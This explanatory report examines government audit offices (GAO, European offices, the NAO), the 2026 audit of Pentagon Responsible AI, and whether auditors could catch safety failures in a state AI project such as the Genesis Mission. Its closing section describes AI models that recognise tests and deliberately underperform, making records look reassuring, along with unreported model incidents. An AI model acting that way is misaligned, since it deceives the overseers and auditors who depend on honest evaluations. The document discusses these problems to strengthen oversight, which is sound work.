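A financial benefit is an estimated cut in costs, a cost the government avoided, or extra revenue. Suppose an agency changes how it buys fuel because of an audit and saves $100 million a year. GAO can claim up to five years of savings, or $500 million, minus the cost of making the change. Its staff must document that the audit led to the change. The estimate usually comes from outside GAO, often from the agency or the Congressional Budget Office. For claims of $500 million or more, a GAO economist checks the method, and two experienced reviewers, both rehired GAO retirees, examine the claim.

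These checks are serious, but they cannot show what the government would have spent without the audit. Agencies and legislators change their minds for many reasons, and others may have demanded the same cut. GAO decides how much credit it deserves, and even its independent reviewers are former colleagues. The total also depends heavily on a few large items. In 2026, four of the largest, including $16.1 billion from changes to the rules for Medicaid experiments, made up 58% of it.

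Another of the four savings was $5.1 billion from making the F-35 more reliable and easier to maintain. GAO reported it in the same year that it found only 44% of the American F-35 fleet mission capable. GAO measures savings against what costs would otherwise have been, so a large saving on a program is poor evidence that the program is going well.

GAO argues that its totals are conservative because it cannot always prove its influence or put a dollar value on it. This is a fair point, especially about safety. In fiscal 2025 GAO counted 1,295 improvements that it could not express in dollars, and placed 48% of them under public safety and security. For example, in December 2024 the federal car safety agency adopted tests of how well new cars protect pedestrians. But the category also includes foreign policy and international trade, so the figure does not measure how many safety failures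 GAO helped to prevent.

GAO reported that it delivered 98% of its work to Congress on time. This is its weakest statistic, because it comes from a survey of congressional staff with a response rate of about 2%.

### Thirty-six years on the High-Risk List

Since 1990 GAO has kept a High-Risk List of government activities that are especially vulnerable to waste, fraud and mismanagement or need major reform. It updates the list every two years, and the February 2025 edition had 38 entries. The list has always included the Pentagon's buying of weapons and the Energy Department's management of contracts, including those for nuclear weapons.

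To leave the list, an agency needs committed leaders, enough people and money, a plan, a way to monitor progress, and results. This is harder than implementing a recommendation, because a department can write every plan that GAO asks for and still remain on the list if its projects are late.

Despite those two entries, the rest of the list suggests that GAO's findings about weapons can make a difference. GAO also added the Pentagon's supply chain management in 1990, and removed it in 2019 after the department had improved how it tracked and distributed equipment. In 2013 GAO narrowed the Energy Department's entry to projects costing $750 million or more, because the department had improved its management of smaller ones.

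Perhaps the large projects are harder. They involve new technology, few possible contractors and members of Congress who want the jobs, and an auditor's recommendation cannot change any of that. GAO also does not show what would have happened without its audits, and weapons buying might have been worse. But after 36 years, there is no reason to expect an audit office to stop a department from starting production too early.

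Officials who agree with GAO sometimes cannot make others comply. In November 2026, GAO found that no Pentagon body responsible for managing fraud risk had enough authority to enforce its policies (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon comptroller lacks authority to enforce fraud-prevention policies, watchdog finds*).

### What gives a recommendation force?

Legislatures act on audit findings most directly by changing a program's funding. In May 2024 GAO reported that the Navy had started building the first of a new class of frigates before finishing the design, and that this had badly delayed the first six ships. That July its auditors gave congressional staff a fact sheet on whether the Navy could realistically buy a seventh in fiscal 2025. Congress, which did not need the Navy's agreement, then provided about $1 billion less than the Navy had requested, the cost of one ship.

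The fact sheet's timing mattered because legislators got it while they were working on the budget. GAO also gives committees unpublished analyses of agencies' budget requests, and one on the Pentagon's unused funds contributed to a $2 billion cut.

Auditors can have influence even in a highly secret program, and a secret audit that reaches the people who write the budget may achieve more than a public one they ignore. GAO says the Pentagon acted on its assessment of one classified program's cost and schedule risks and will save about $4 billion between 2024 and 2028. The assessment reached Congress through oral briefings. Outsiders cannot check GAO's claim, or even learn what the program was.

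Congress can also turn a recommendation into law. GAO counted more than 60 instructions to agencies in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act that were consistent with its work, and more than 30 provisions in that year's spending bills that drew on it. The first count may include ideas that Congress had independently. Agencies have to take a statute more seriously than an audit, but even with Congress involved, the F-35 program took years to get separate targets for its upgrades.

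Congress, however, does not reliably act on GAO's recommendations. In April 2026 GAO had 277 open recommendations to Congress, the oldest almost 25 years old.

Hearings are putting pressure on agencies less often. GAO officials testified 72 times in fiscal 2022, 46 times in 2025 and 47 times in 2026. GAO had hoped for 90 in 2025 and blamed the shortfall partly on committees holding fewer hearings. Legislators and other witnesses cited its work at more than 185 other hearings that year. Those citations help, but they don't require officials from the audited agency to explain to a committee why nothing has changed.

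Press coverage helps mostly by making legislators curious. Newspaper stories about the P-reactor at Savannah River led two committees to ask GAO for its 1988 investigation, and Computer Weekly kept writing about the Chinook's software long after the ministry considered the matter closed. A secret finding, such as one sent to Britain's planned committee on nuclear spending, gets no such coverage.

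### Do auditors slow innovation?

Some critics think that programs pay too much attention to auditors. An official is more likely to receive a critical report for taking a risk that fails than for avoiding risks and delivering something mediocre on schedule. Auditors also study existing programs, and rarely consider what was lost because nobody tried to build a better machine. Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official, makes a related argument in *Recoding America* (2023), which describes public servants who follow procedures faithfully and produce software that does not work for the people who need it.

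GAO's AI audit partly supports these critics. In all seven recommendations, GAO asked the Pentagon to write something, such as guidance, a procedure or a plan. Writing documents takes time from people who could be building or testing, and it is much easier for GAO to verify that a document exists than that it helped.

To save time, the Navy started building its new frigate before finishing the design. By November 2025 the first ship was running about three years late, and the Navy canceled all but two of the class. GAO had warned against rushing both the frigate and the F-35, but it does not generally recommend slow programs. Based on its studies of successful companies, it favors building a basic version quickly, trying it with users and improving it in short cycles. When auditors ask for a test before a large order, they are also protecting money for later experiments.

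The objection is stronger when delay is dangerous. A country at war may be right to use an unproven weapon, and an auditor reviewing that decision two years later will see the weapon's faults more clearly than the emergency. Auditors could record what officials knew when they decided and what harm waiting would have caused. They would then criticize officials who ignored a test result without faulting those who took a reasonable risk that turned out badly.

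### GAO's budget and its disputes with the White House

An audit office needs protection from the people it criticizes. The US President cannot dismiss the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. Only Congress can, by impeachment or a joint resolution. But this protection is limited, because the President nominates the Comptroller General and Congress decides GAO's budget each year.

In 2025 Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's appropriation almost in half, from about $812 million to $415 million. Congress rejected the cut that November and kept funding flat. Flat funding is still a small cut after inflation, and the proposed cut may influence which disputes GAO takes on in the future.

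In May 2025 DOGE tried to assign a team to GAO. GAO refused, saying it belongs to Congress, not the executive branch.

The larger dispute is over money that Congress approved and the administration did not spend. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits a President's power to withhold such funds and lets the Comptroller General sue to release them. *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that GAO has ruled that the Trump administration repeatedly broke this law. The White House budget office disputes the findings. In 2025 the Supreme Court suggested that GAO may be the only one able to sue under the act. Republicans and Democrats have urged GAO to sue, but it had not done so by mid-November 2026.

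### Who will run GAO?

Comptroller General Gene Dodaro finished his term at the end of December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown has been GAO's acting head since then. A 1980 law creates a commission of congressional leaders from both parties to recommend at least three candidates to the President. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) recounts how earlier commissions took applications, held interviews and deliberated, sometimes for more than a year.

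This time the commission did not meet. On the afternoon of November 11, 2026, Senate Republican staff asked some Democratic offices for names and gave them until eight the next morning. Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the responsible Senate committee, replied that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months. He also pointed out that the two parties had sent the President separate lists last time, though they did so only after the commission had interviewed about 20 candidates and failed to agree.

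On November 16 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office. Ueland is an experienced Senate aide who knows the budget well. He would also be auditing an administration he had helped to run, and would decide whether to sue it over decisions his own office had defended. Democratic leaders called the selection "a sham". At his hearing three days later, Ueland told senators "I'm not here as a plant" and said he had hardly discussed the job with his boss, the budget director Russell Vought, according to Heckman and Newhouse (2026), in *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*

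A new Comptroller General could not simply cancel GAO's audits, because Congress requests or requires most of them. In fiscal 2025 GAO spent 96% of its audit resources on such work and the rest on subjects that the Comptroller General chose. But the Comptroller General decides how hard to press an agency that withholds records, and can let a refusal pass without sending a demand letter or suing. That discretion matters most in secret programs, where few legislators would notice that a refusal had gone unchallenged.

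The committee approved Ueland by December 1, but Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, kept him out of a group of nominees the Senate planned to confirm together, Heckman (2026) reported in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*. Tillis said he objected to the process, not to Ueland, and the next day he said he would continue to block him, according to Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026). On December 5, Ueland was still waiting for a vote, weeks before Republicans were due to hand over control of Congress.

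## How do audit offices examine AI today?

Audit offices have published detailed instructions for testing AI systems, but most of their AI audits examine the records, rules and staff around a system. The question "is this AI trustworthy?" is too vague to audit, so auditors start by splitting it into smaller questions that they can answer from a document, a test or an interview.

### GAO's framework

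GAO published its AI accountability framework in June 2021, after a two-day forum with experts from government, industry and nonprofit groups. The framework lists 31 practices under four principles. GAO included a practice only if at least two independent sources considered it important.

| Principle | Practices | Example of what an auditor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9 | Who is responsible for correcting the system's faults? |
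| Data | 8 | Where did the data used to build the system come from? |
| Performance | 9 | What tests has the agency run to find errors and limits? |
| Monitoring | 5 | How far can the system's results drift before someone must act? |

To examine where a system's data came from, for example, the auditor collects the agency's data management plans and inventories, then checks whether they clearly identify the sources and whether the data suits the system's purpose. Interviews with the data scientists and managers help show whether the records are complete.

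GAO used this practice to audit software at the Department of Homeland Security that looks for personal information in reports of cyber threats. According to OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*, GAO checked the department against 11 practices from the framework and found that it had fully carried out four and partly carried out five. Officials said the department had not documented the sources of the data used to develop the software or assessed the data's reliability.

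This affects whether anyone can trust the software's test results. Suppose the software checks 10,000 reports, of which 100 contain personal information. It flags 120 reports, 80 of them correctly. It has wrongly flagged 40 reports and missed 20, so its accuracy is 99.4%, but its recall, the share of real cases it finds, is only 80%.

GAO's procedures call for auditors to run test cases through a model and check its recall as well as its accuracy. Even the 80% figure means little if nobody knows where the data came from, because the developers may have trained the software on some of the same reports, and the test would then partly measure how well the software had memorized them. GAO's finding does not show how often the department's software misses personal information, but it is a good reason to doubt any figure the department might give.

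### The European guide

Norway's audit office developed the guide *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) with data scientists from the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. It covers how to audit machine learning, the kind of AI that infers its rules from examples. According to the Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, the five offices drew on pilot audits of AI and their experience with ordinary software.

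The NAO's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* describes some of the problems auditors found. Developers often concentrate on improving one numerical score and neglect the law, transparency or fairness. The officials who will use the model rarely build it themselves, and may not tell the developers what they need.

GAO's framework describes an American health care model that gave patients risk scores to help decide who should receive extra care. Its developers used past medical spending as a stand-in for medical need, but Black patients tended to spend less than equally sick white patients, so they received lower scores. The model could have predicted spending very accurately and still directed extra care to the wrong people. Researchers found the fault by comparing the health of Black and white patients who had the same score.

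An auditor can repeat that comparison if the agency has the data, but it is harder to test how a system will behave in situations its developers did not foresee, or when someone is trying to fool it. One expert at GAO's forum warned that existing tests may not give enough confidence to support strong requirements for robustness or trustworthiness. The expert suggested relying less on AI in such cases, supervising it more closely or redesigning it to make it easier to test.

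### The 2026 audit of military AI

On October 14, 2026, GAO published an audit of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A Senate committee had asked for the audit in a report on the 2025 defense bill. GAO used the Pentagon's own policy as its standard, in particular six tenets from a 2021 memo by the Deputy Defense Secretary, which cover areas including oversight, testing, requirements and staff training.

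GAO surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI use each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents, which can carry out tasks with some independence. The survey ran from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

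| Subject of the question | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
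| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

All ten components had taken at least one step to apply the tenet on governance. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain some of the gaps. She also said that the tenets came from a memo, not a formal department instruction (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The four components without matching requirements had therefore fallen short of a policy the Pentagon wanted them to follow, but had not necessarily broken a rule.

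GAO also found problems at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is responsible for the policy. A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI posts there, including one for an AI ethicist, but the office had filled only three by February 2026. Officials said it was unlikely to fill the others during a reorganization. In April 2026, the office's records listed 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI as unfinished.

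The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. During the gap, four components ran into problems that they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting information about other components' practices while setting up its own oversight.

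GAO recommended that the office give the council a charter and deal with its staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both by email but had not acted on either by October 22. GAO also suggested that Congress order the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, including one about its AI workforce. In August 2024 the Pentagon told GAO that it planned to label the jobs in that workforce by September 2026 but needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information.

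The recommendations do not resolve a more basic conflict. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI and also oversees whether components use it responsibly. GAO objected to a similar arrangement at the nuclear weapons plants in 1981. The AI office has also moved down the hierarchy, since it reported directly to the Deputy Defense Secretary until August 2025 and now reports to an under secretary.

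### What can a survey of officials establish?

A survey quickly shows what officials know and which procedures they say they follow. Some of the answers in GAO's survey are quite believable because they reflect badly on the people who gave them. An official has little reason to claim falsely that a system lacks safety requirements. The three officials who did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems also revealed a problem, even if monitoring plans existed, because they were the people GAO had asked to describe those systems.

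Favorable answers are weaker evidence than unfavorable ones. When seven officials say monitoring will happen, an auditor still has to find out who will do it, what they will measure and whether it has funding. The answers about risk are also ambiguous. Six components had identified operational risks and four had found none, but a careful team should find some risks in a target recognition system, so the four may be more worrying.

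GAO warned that its results do not describe the whole department. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and GAO asked about ten. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 12% to 74%.

Most importantly, the survey cannot show whether a system works. An official can accurately report that a target recognition program has an oversight board, a monitoring plan and a full set of requirements, but the program may still mistake a school bus for a missile launcher. GAO's own framework includes a procedure for checking whether a system works, in which auditors collect the model and its code and run test cases through it, but its published findings on the ten systems rest on what officials reported and documented.

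The answers were also 14 months old when GAO published them, although it updated its descriptions of the systems to March 2026. By then the policy had changed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy in January 2026 that put the department on a "wartime footing" and set new deadlines. Under the strategy, Responsible AI means using models without supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Hegseth said that month that moving too slowly was a bigger risk to national security than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

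GAO does not set the policy, so if the Pentagon rewrites the tenets to require less, GAO could find better compliance in a future audit even if the systems have not improved.

### Uses that the public cannot see

Auditors cannot select a system for examination if it is missing from their list. GAO's 2022 audit found that the Pentagon's early AI inventory left out classified activities. The newer count of 378 uses is also incomplete. Officials told GAO that they were still collecting information and that the true number was probably higher.

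Most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt. As a result, when GAO later studied generative AI at 12 agencies, it could review inventories from only 11. An enemy could learn from a public list which weapons use AI. That risk justifies withholding the list from the public, but it doesn't justify the department's lack of a complete secret list for itself and its auditors.

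GAO has been able to see more than the public. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), its auditors went through a classified list of more than 200 Pentagon AI activities with defense officials and chose four to study. But GAO still depended on the Pentagon to include the right activities on the list.

Inventories of AI systems are unreliable even where secrecy is not the main problem. In an earlier GAO review of 23 civilian and other federal agencies, 20 reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned AI uses, but some entries were incomplete. Dutch auditors asked 70 government organizations about AI in 2024 and learned of 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the country's public algorithm register.

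Secrecy can also prevent a program from using safety tools. The Marine Corps told GAO in the 2025 survey that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. Developers of some of the Pentagon's most sensitive AI may therefore have less help checking it than developers of unclassified programs. Another obstacle, according to the Air Force, was that companies did not disclose enough about the data and algorithms in their models.

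On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and moved it to a new website, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts urged the office to share more information with the public, as it had under its old name.

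### Learning from AI purchases

Federal agencies buy much of their AI from companies, so an auditor's access often depends on the contract's terms. For its April 2026 report, GAO studied 13 AI purchases at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which handles buying for much of the government. Its auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved.

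None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from these purchases. The White House budget office had told agencies to share such lessons through an online library, but officials said they were not prepared to do so because their agencies' policies did not require them to collect the lessons. All four agencies agreed to change those policies.

The missing lessons include how to write contract terms on testing and data rights. Britain's Mk3 Chinooks spent years in storage partly because a badly written contract made it hard for the Ministry of Defence to get the software code. An agency that makes a similar mistake with an AI system may not warn other agencies, which could then repeat it.

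Some agencies buy AI as a service, which can be cheaper and simpler than owning the system. The company runs the system and supplies the results, so the agency may have neither the model nor its training data, both of which GAO instructs auditors to collect.

### Audits of individual algorithms

Dutch auditors have gone further than most in examining particular systems. They began work on a framework as public bodies made more use of algorithms, which include simple calculation rules as well as AI. According to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, public concern grew after a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, breached European law. The Netherlands Court of Audit published its framework in 2021. The EUROSAI IT Working Group, a technology group of European audit offices, says the framework covers data quality and the effect on citizens, and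 is meant to let different auditors judge algorithms in the same way.

In May 2022 the Court of Audit published its audit of nine algorithms that government bodies were using. Three met all of its basic requirements. The failures of the other six exposed the government to risks such as bias, data leaks, unauthorized access and poor control over how the algorithms performed. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in an algorithm that predicted where crimes were likely.

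Unlike GAO's survey, this gave Parliament a judgment on each algorithm and named the organization responsible for fixing it. The judgments still mostly concerned safeguards. If the police have never checked an algorithm for bias, the auditors can report that without knowing whether the algorithm is biased. Nine examples also cannot show how common such faults are across the Dutch government.

The NAO has examined a live AI system as part of a financial audit. Britain's welfare department uses machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit. In 2023 the NAO reported that the department had only a limited ability to test whether the model treated some groups unfairly, partly because many claimants had not answered optional questions about their background. It was useful to establish this before the department expanded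 its use of such models.

The larger projects of 2025 and 2026 have had a broader scope. In March 2026, twelve audit offices, including those of France, Italy, Poland and Switzerland, completed a joint audit under EUROSAI, the organization of European audit offices. The audit examined whether governments were prepared to use AI, according to SAI Israel (2026), the Israeli audit office that coordinated the work. The State Audit Office of Latvia's *The public sector of Latvia faces similar challenges in implementing artificial intelligence* (2026) lists unclear goals and benefits among the problems. Unclear goals matter for later audits because auditors cannot judge whether a system works unless its purpose has been defined.

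The NAO has also worked with the audit offices of Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands to write a newer catalogue and a tool for auditing AI. Both cover a system's whole life, including evaluation before use, control of later changes and monitoring during live operation. Controlling changes is especially important for AI that a company updates regularly, since a test from March may be a poor guide to the version in use by June. Agencies can learn from the catalogue in advance what evidence auditors will want. This should help them keep better records, although an agency can also learn to produce the right documents without making its system any safer.

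### Do auditors have the technical skills?

GAO is better equipped than most audit offices. It has a Chief Scientist, a team of science and technology specialists, and an Innovation Lab where staff can try out AI tools in a separate, secure space. The specialists developed GAO's 2021 framework and can advise auditors on other teams.

GAO's *AI Strategy* (August 2026) describes how the office uses AI in its own work. Staff must review anything AI produces for an audit before using it, base it on sources they can verify, and disclose that they used AI. GAO also says that AI cannot replace the evidence auditors gather by visiting sites and talking to people. This limit is sensible because GAO's reports are of little use if readers doubt the facts in them.

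GAO rated its own progress in five areas as "foundational" or "developing", the lower two of three levels. Data and infrastructure got the lowest rating. GAO acknowledged that it still had to create a system for recording where the data in its AI tools comes from. It had criticized the Department of Homeland Security for lacking the same kind of record.

Auditors who use AI to search documents gain some experience of its mistakes, but this does not teach them how to test a target recognition system. Many other offices are less advanced. *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, a May 2026 OECD paper based on consultations with 15 audit institutions, describes their use of AI as at an early stage and lists limited technical expertise among the main obstacles.

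No national audit office is publicly known to have tested a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, for dangerous abilities or behavior. Specialist bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute do that work. GAO has published studies of how generative AI works and the risks it poses, but these are not audits of particular models.

The existing guides also suit narrow systems better than general-purpose models. An auditor can give a target recognition program a thousand labeled pictures and count its errors. A general-purpose model can write code, advise a commander or operate other software, and many of those tasks have no single correct answer to check against. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing AI algorithms*, a 2025 article, identifies a gap in existing methods for auditing AI and proposes a framework for audit offices that covers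 generative AI. Even with a better method, auditors would need the developer's test results and enough access to the model to repeat some of the tests. An agency that only rents the model may be unable to provide either.

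## Could an audit office catch a safety failure in a state AI project?

An audit office could probably discover that a state AI project had left safety jobs unfilled or skipped tests it had promised to run. It would be much less likely to find a fault that the project's own engineers had missed. Its chances would also depend on which part of the government ran the project, because that would largely determine what the auditors could see.

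### What such a project might look like

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at every kind of mental work. The original Manhattan Project secretly built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The commission can only make recommendations to Congress, and there is no public evidence that such an AI program exists.

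In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Chessen and Martell, the latter a former and first head of the Pentagon's AI office, argued against copying the Manhattan Project because a secret, centralized project would lose the public's trust and concentrate power in a few hands. They preferred an open, civilian effort like the Apollo program. An open project would also be easier to audit, because university scientists and rival companies might notice a fault and publish it. An auditor of a secret project would have almost nobody outside to ask.

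*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the government could run AI development less dangerously, without taking a position on whether it should. A board of technical experts would have the legal power to stop the project from training or deploying a large model. The engineers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before training, after the main stage of training, before staff began using the model, and before the model got access to more data or systems. Junior staff could briefly halt a training run, and anyone could register a formal objection.

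These ideas draw on expert interviews and practice in other industries, and nobody has tried all of them together on an AI project. Each would help auditors by producing paperwork they could check later.

The closest existing effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade by connecting AI to the Energy Department's laboratories, supercomputers and data. Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared it to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, according to the American Institute of Physics.

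About 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion to Genesis by November 2026, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Companies had pledged another $2.5 billion in computing, access to their models and other help. The Department of Energy counted 297 projects in the first year in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

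Genesis is much more open than the Manhattan Project was. The department announces its awards, invites universities to apply, and publishes a list of partner companies that includes Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Much of the work applies AI to ordinary scientific problems, such as running the power grid or designing new materials.

Some of it is closer to what the commission had in mind. Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that the first awards included $30 million for a group led by Argonne National Laboratory to build self-improving AI models. Department of Energy slides from March 2026 show that this group has teams for AI self-improvement, model evaluation, and safety and security. The nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, handles the national security challenges through a separate process.

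### Has anyone audited Genesis?

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that GAO or the Energy Department's inspector general had begun an audit of Genesis. An audit could be under way without public notice, and the program is only a year old, so it has few results to examine. But the inspector general's office has said enough about its plans and staff to show how an audit might work.

The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General published *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) three weeks after the launch. The report said the department should set up a comprehensive framework for governing AI, but it did not mention Genesis. The office's budget request, *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, lists the department's growing AI program among the high-risk areas the office plans to monitor.

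The same request would cut the office's staff to 237 in fiscal 2027, from 272 in 2026 and 355 in 2025, a drop of a third in two years. It would also cut spending on training by 63% from 2026. The office's examples of its staff's special skills include accounting, data analysis, cybersecurity and fraud investigation, but not testing AI models. The staff also have to cover nuclear warheads, radioactive waste and government loans.

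An inspector general can hire outside experts. The accounting firm KPMG carried out the audit for the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026). The office withheld the full report from the public because it contained restricted information, and released only highlights. A safety audit of Genesis models could easily be withheld in the same way.

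The Department of Energy's inspector general has already reviewed AI in the department's intelligence branch and urged the branch to start using more of it, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog says DOE needs to improve data analytics*. The inspector general was checking whether the branch had complied with an intelligence law. Auditors generally apply the standards set by law, so if Congress tells a state AI project to move fast and says nothing about safety, the project's auditors may spend their time reporting delays.

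Auditors would have less trouble with some questions about money. The director of Genesis, Darío Gil, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). A financial audit could settle this by checking what Congress approved and where the money went. It would be harder to judge whether the mission is working. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues in *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* that Congress should require clarity about the mission's concrete goals, which auditors would also need.

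### The project's home would decide the access

If the government trained the same model in four different places, under the same level of secrecy, GAO would have a different chance of seeing the test results in each.

| Home of the project | What could keep GAO out | GAO's past experience there |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Contractors hold many of the records, and nuclear weapons data requires a special clearance | Decades of audits of the weapons plants |
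| Defense Department | Officials who control a secret program's access list must approve each auditor | Regular audits, and briefings to Congress on highly classified weapons |
| Intelligence agency | GAO cannot sue for records of designated foreign intelligence activities | Refusals by the CIA, but once a permanent office at the NSA |
| White House | Officials can claim that the records are advice to the President | A failed lawsuit over Vice President Cheney's energy task force |

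The Energy Department would probably be the best of the four for an auditor, but its files would still be scattered. About 90% of its budget goes to contractors, who pass 30% to 50% of their share on to subcontractors. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that some sites resisted cybersecurity instructions from headquarters, which site officials called "unfunded mandates". If a laboratory treated AI safety rules the same way, an auditor who read only the headquarters policy would not find out.

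An intelligence agency might protect a model better from theft, which is a good reason to put the project there. But the President could then designate the project as foreign intelligence, especially if the model helped analyze intercepted messages. The White House would be even worse in one respect, because it has no inspector general to take GAO's place.

Responsibility for a project may also be split between offices. The executive order on Genesis makes the Energy Secretary responsible for carrying out the mission within the department, but gives "general leadership" to the President's science adviser (White House, 2025). By July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described the mission as led by the White House. An auditor might therefore get a laboratory's poor test results from the Energy Department but not a White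 House memo explaining why the laboratory should go ahead anyway.

Auditors could also lose access over time, even if audit law stayed the same, if more of the work on the Genesis platform became secret. LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that the order did not settle who may use the platform, how the government will vet users, or whether the platform will serve science broadly or mainly national security.

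### Six kinds of safety failure

To catch a failure, an auditor needs a record of it, access to that record, the ability to understand it, and enough time left for someone to act. If each of these four conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met, the auditor would succeed only about 41% of the time. If the chance of access fell to 20% because the project moved to an intelligence agency, the overall chance would drop to about 10%, even if the auditors were as skilled as before.

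Nobody has measured how likely an audit office is to catch a safety failure in a state AI project, so the estimates below are based mostly on the results of past audits of weapons and nuclear plants.

| Failure | Does a record exist? | Does the auditor get it? | Does the auditor understand it? | Is there still time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfilled safety posts | Yes | Usually | Yes | Often |
| Skipped tests | Yes, if a plan required them | Usually | Mostly | If auditors check before the model is in use |
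| Overruled objections | If someone wrote them down | Uncertain | Yes, but not who was right | Sometimes |
| Unreported incidents | Perhaps, in computer logs | Only by asking for the logs | With technical help | Usually not |
| A fault nobody inside knows of | No | No | No | No |
| A model that behaves differently when tested | Yes, but it is misleading | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

**Unfilled posts** are easy to find because even a secret project needs a staff list and a payroll. GAO found seven of ten Responsible AI posts empty at the Pentagon's AI office. The Energy Department lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025, so an auditor of Genesis could reasonably start by asking which of those who left had supervised the laboratories' computing work. But even a fully staffed office may do poor work.

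Skipped tests are almost as easy to catch if the project has promised in writing to run them. A project in a hurry may instead shorten its test plan so that it appears to have done everything required. An auditor can catch this by comparing old versions of the plan with the current one and asking who approved the changes. The pressure to shorten the plan would be strong. Gil told a House committee in December 2025 that "we just have to act like our lives depend on it", and warned that an adversary who moved faster could end up 1,000 times better.

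**Records of overruled objections** made Britain's Chinook audit useful, even though the auditors sided with the ministry. Such records exist only if somebody is willing to write the objection down. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a representative argue the objector's case, so that the objector can stay anonymous, and that a panel outside the objector's chain of command review it. An auditor could then count the objections, see how long each took to resolve and check whether the decision-makers had read them. Officials might respond that these papers are internal deliberation, one of the categories that the President or the White House budget director can certify as off limits.

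Unreported incidents take more investigation to find. Suppose computer logs show that staff stopped a model 40 times because it was doing something it should not, but the project reported only 12 of these incidents. An auditor can ask about the other 28 without understanding the model, but needs the logs and someone who can tell an emergency stop from routine maintenance. Because the audit comes after the incidents, at best it gets the project to report the next one.

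If nobody on the project knows about a fault, the project's records won't show it. Auditors could find it only by testing the model themselves, which would be new work for an audit office. They could still ask what kinds of tests the project had never tried. Asking this might have exposed the Patriot missile's clock error, but it helps only if the auditor can think of the missing test.

A model that behaves differently when tested is a worse problem for an auditor than a missing record, because the file looks complete and reassuring. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell when they are being tested and may deliberately do badly when testers are looking for dangerous abilities. An auditor who repeated the project's tests would then get the same false result and might take it as confirmation.

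An auditor can check whether the project takes seriously the possibility that its model is deceptive. Anthropic, for example, has a team whose job is to show how the company's own safety methods could fail, and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends something similar for a state project. An auditor could ask whether such a team existed, what it had found and whether anyone had acted on its findings. From the answers, the auditor could judge how hard the project had looked for deception, but not whether the model was in fact deceptive.

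### A training error that Google reported

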